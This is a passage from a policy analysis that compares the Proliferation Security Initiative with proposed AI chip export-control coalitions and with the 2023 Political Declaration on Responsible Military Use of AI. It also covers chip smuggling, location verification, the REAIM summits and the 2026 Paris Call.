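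The PSI never demanded that countries choose sides, and even China helped with some interdictions without joining. A chip coalition couldn't be neutral in the same way, because China is its target. But a hub that refuses to choose sides might still act on a tip about a fraudulent cargo, and an ultimatum would put that help at risk. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, already calls the declaration's signatories an exclusive "small circle".

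### The charge that Washington exempts itself

Some of the sharpest criticism of US policy comes from Americans who want tighter controls. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". A group of senators wrote to the Commerce Department on 12 November about remote access, smuggling and the US-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

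A government in South-East Asia could make the same complaint about the United States. Washington approved 879,000 chips for China in six months, more than six times the CNAS median estimate for a full year of smuggling, although the chips may differ in power and the approved ones may not have shipped. The new licence rule also exempts American-owned buyers in the five listed countries. Singapore would be detaining goods and losing some of its own trade while Nvidia sold to Chinese firms under licence.

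Officials have answered parts of this. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that sales to any company with a Chinese parent need a licence, wherever the buyer is, and some Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. BIS (2026) says the November rule brings remote access into line with existing controls on shipments while still promoting American technology for legitimate commercial use. There is a case for distinguishing licensed sales from smuggling, since a licence lets the government choose the buyer and the model of chip. But that doesn't explain why an American-owned data centre in Malaysia should escape a requirement that a Malaysian-owned one must meet.

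Partners also have reason to wonder about their own access, because the United States briefly curbed foreign use of two of Anthropic's most capable AI models in 2026. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, said the aim was to protect infrastructure, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

### What other tools would add

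The PSI depends on tips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would create a new source of tips by requiring "a location verification mechanism" on export-controlled chips. A bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House days later (Mulligan, 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The Chip Security Act was still a bill when ProPakistani described it after the March 2026 smuggling charges.

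One way to verify location is to time how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. CNAS favours software checks of this kind and suggests that BIS could already require them as a condition of export licences. In the Singapore example, the 300 servers would fail their next check after leaving, and investigators would know which buyer to visit. Nvidia has objected to "backdoors" and "kill switches" in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill forbids them. Authorities would still have to seize the smuggled chips, and location checks wouldn't flag a server that stays in Singapore but is used by a Chinese customer.

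A shared regional enforcement unit would provide investigators who stay on a case after the cargo clears customs. The joint check in Singapore suggests how one might work. American and local officers could visit buyers regularly, compare company records across borders and follow a smuggler from one shell company to the next. Cotton has urged the Commerce Department to work with Malaysia's government against smuggling, according to Roll Call. Funding is a constraint for the United States. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

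Treaties would give hubs the legal duty they now lack. The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would bar advanced chip exports to states without internationally certified regulation of frontier AI. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, goes further and allows the seizure of chips. Under either, a customs service could act on national law, not just a foreign government's request, if its legislature had written the treaty into that law. Both would require far more of governments than the PSI's two pages did, and no government has adopted either.

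## Comparing the initiative with the 2023 declaration on military AI

A chip coalition would do the same kind of work as the PSI. The Political Declaration is voluntary, like the PSI, but it deals with how armed forces develop and use AI, in payroll and logistics software as well as in weapons.

### Drafting and endorsements

The United States published the Declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then working at the Pentagon, wrote it, according to Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*. Much of the content came from existing US military rules. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) trace the clause on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles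 for AI and point to a very similar NATO principle. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the Declaration.

The first version of the declaration had twelve guidelines. US officials told reporters that they wanted backers in Asia and Latin America as well as NATO, according to Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023). But no government other than the United States publicly signed on in The Hague, and none had by the end of October, according to an article in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023).

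By then Washington had negotiated a new version with other governments, cutting the list to ten measures. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 31 countries had endorsed it (Kahn 2024, *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*). Steene and Jenks say 32, perhaps because they count the United States. The total reached 47 by mid-November (Vergun 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). Growth then slowed, and a year later 58 states had endorsed it. They included Libya, Malawi and Singapore, but not China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

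### What the negotiations changed

Most of the changes to the declaration came from haggling over single words, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024). Some made the text stricter. The final version adds a warning about automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too readily.

Other changes loosened the February guidelines, which Inside Unmanned Systems reprinted in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. States no longer have to publish their principles for military AI, only to adopt and implement them. The February text called on states to build systems that people could switch off, whereas the final text gives this as an example of a suitable safeguard. The February text also called on endorsing states to discuss how the guidelines should apply to their exports of military AI. The final text doesn't mention exports,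 so it lacks the only passage that came close to the PSI's subject.

The biggest loss was a clause saying humans should keep control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. A senior State Department official had presented the clause as a key part of the Declaration. Depp explains that many states without nuclear weapons were reluctant to endorse it because they felt agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would make the weapons seem legitimate.

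Dropping the clause made little difference in the short run because it mattered only to nuclear powers, and the three that endorsed the declaration in 2023 (the United States, Britain and France) had already made the same commitment together. Depp and Kahn both urged Washington to pursue that commitment separately with the other nuclear powers, which had more to concede.

### What endorsing states promise

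The final text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces, runs to two pages. It lists ten measures that states "should" take, followed by six things that endorsing states "will" do. Four of the measures show how much it asks:

- **Law.** States should take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to make sure they use military AI in line with international humanitarian law. Steene and Jenks say that training, or a system for reporting violations, could also count.
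- **Testing.** Systems should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing" for their defined uses throughout their working lives. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the state should check that critical safety features still work.
- **Safeguards.** States should be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by deactivating the system. Steene and Jenks compare this to the automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a person could.
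- **Records.** A state's own defence staff should be able to understand and audit the data, methods and design procedures behind a system. Steene and Jenks add that the measure gives outsiders no such access.

Endorsing states say they will implement the measures, make their commitment public and "release appropriate information" about what they have done. They also promise to keep meeting, to refine the measures or add new ones, and to promote them to other countries.

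The states that endorsed the Declaration first met on 19 and 20 March 2024, at the University of Maryland. Sixty countries took part, 46 as endorsers and 14 as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). Pentagon staff demonstrated an online toolkit that guides officials through the responsible development of AI. The participants set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led one on testing and safeguards, Canada and Portugal led one on training and documentation, and Austria led one on legal review, senior oversight and bias. The groups were to work for a year, until a second full meeting in 2025.

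Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said afterwards that the Declaration must not be "just a piece of paper". Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, said that countries still needed benchmarks and metrics to show that they were following the principles. PSI exercises at least let officials practise finding and stopping a shipment, whereas the officials in Maryland compared policies.

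### Two texts of the same kind

No drafter appears to have named the PSI as a model, so the likeness is structural. Steene and Jenks mention only Pentagon and NATO sources. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official who launched the Declaration, came close to linking the two in a March 2024 speech, *Meeting the 21st Century's Security Challenges Together*. She listed the Declaration among her department's nonproliferation achievements, just before the department's work with partners' ships and aircraft against illicit North Korean oil transfers, but she didn't mention the PSI.

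Kahn cites a different precedent, the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. Rivals shared information to avoid misreading each other, through arrangements such as the Washington-Moscow hotline, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and the advance notice of troop movements agreed in Helsinki in 1975.

| | PSI | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Eleven states, in about three months | The United States alone, then a revision with other states over nearly nine months |
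| Joining | Public endorsement | Public endorsement |
| Promise | To stop weapons-related cargo, within existing law | To develop, test and use military AI responsibly, within existing law |
| Whose conduct it concerns | Mainly that of traders, shippers and buyers | That of the endorsing state's own armed forces |
| Evidence that states keep it | A few disclosed interdictions | Whatever each state chooses to release |
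| What remains without the sponsor | Customs powers, UN resolutions, boarding treaties | The law of armed conflict and each state's own policies |

The most important difference is whose conduct each arrangement can affect. PSI members can stop a shipment to Iran without Iran's agreement, whereas the Declaration affects only the forces of states that endorse it. China could make up for its absence from the PSI by helping to stop particular shipments, but no other country can test China's targeting software for it.

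The initiative and the declaration also place the burden on different parties. When customs officers seize centrifuge parts, the trader usually loses most. A military that delays a new weapon for more testing bears the burden itself, and may worry that its rivals are not waiting. But armed forces have their own reasons to want systems that work. Kahn points out that AI can perform flawlessly in tests and then fail in the field, which gives a commander good reason to test thoroughly whether or not a rival does.

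Compliance is harder to see under the Declaration than under the PSI. A government that passes on a tip under the PSI can often find out whether its partner stopped the container, but one that hears a briefing on another country's testing policy under the Declaration can't check whether that country follows it. Kahn, who supports the Declaration, wanted endorsing states to find a way to measure progress.

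### The argument over opt-in declarations

One argument for opt-in texts is speed. UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons began in 2013 and proceed by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Ten years later, governments had not agreed on a definition of the weapons. The first 31 states endorsed the Declaration in under nine months, and it covers every military use of AI. A government that disliked the text could stay out but couldn't prevent others from endorsing it.

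Campaigners for a treaty think the Declaration sacrificed too much for this speed. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it an attempt to "radically undermine" work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the American Journal of International Law article. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder but also found the Declaration insufficient. Kahn replies that the UN talks and the Declaration can reinforce each other. This argument would be more persuasive if the United States had not opposed a binding agreement in those talks.

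Depp favours the Declaration but argues that talking only to governments that already agree does little to change behaviour, because it merely records an existing norm. Horowitz's answer was that the endorsing states were "not just the usual suspects", as DefenseScoop (2024) reported. For a country with no policy on military AI, ten measures and a free toolkit could be a useful start. But there is little evidence that the Declaration has had an effect. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described in Maryland how they were putting the principles into practice, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD* (2024). However, South Korea and the Netherlands had founded the REAIM summits and would probably have developed such policies anyway.

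Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told TheBlaze that the countries whose military AI is most worrying were absent. Horowitz said the invitation was open to everyone and the norms were ones "all countries should be able to get behind", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD hoping to build international cooperation on responsible AI, autonomy* (2024). Kahn's Cold War examples support Montgomery's criticism. The hotline, the naval agreement and the Helsinki rules reduced the risk of war because both Washington and Moscow took part.

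Some governments also object that initiatives outside the UN fragment the rules and undercut more inclusive efforts, a view recorded in the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The UN can gather more support. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. But the resolution's main practical step was to arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva, which is less specific than any of the Declaration's ten measures.

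### When the sponsor lost interest

The Declaration's process stopped after the change of US administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The second full meeting apparently never took place. Four other governments were leading or co-leading working groups, but they did not keep the process going without the United States.

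The United States was also one of the five countries that voted against the UN resolution, although it had supported an earlier version. It said the text risked starting down a path towards "a global governance regime". The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". The administration objects to international rules rather than to reliable military AI. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the United States told the UN that secure and robust systems would reduce unintentional harm in war.

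The PSI, by contrast, outlasted the administration that created it and was still recruiting members in 2024. One likely reason is that customs officers can keep stopping illegal cargo under national law whether or not diplomats meet. The Declaration involved little comparable work outside its meetings, and only about a year passed between its first full meeting and the change of government.

### The A Coruña summit

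The REAIM summits are a further test because middle powers run them. In 2023, 57 governments, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action in The Hague. More than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. The Blueprint brought back language on human control of nuclear weapons. According to Just Security, this was the main reason China refused to support it.

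At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome document. Neither the United States nor China did. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that tension between Washington and its European allies made some governments hesitant to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were also uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that they will restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

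China did not support the document, even though it left out human control of nuclear weapons. The document also omitted a permanent forum for dialogue, which an expert commission had recommended, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). No one had announced a fourth summit by the end of the A Coruña summit.

Support has grown a little since. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now has 45 names, including Norway and the Philippines, the two countries Depp had most wanted to join the US text. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the summits could take over some of the 2023 declaration's training and advisory work, with or without the great powers. This would help countries that want to use AI safely but leave out the two largest AI powers.

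Another voluntary coalition, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, appeared on 9 November 2026. Its first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Unlike the PSI and the Political Declaration, it includes the firms that build the technology, and they have promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the French group CeSIA says the text lacks teeth.
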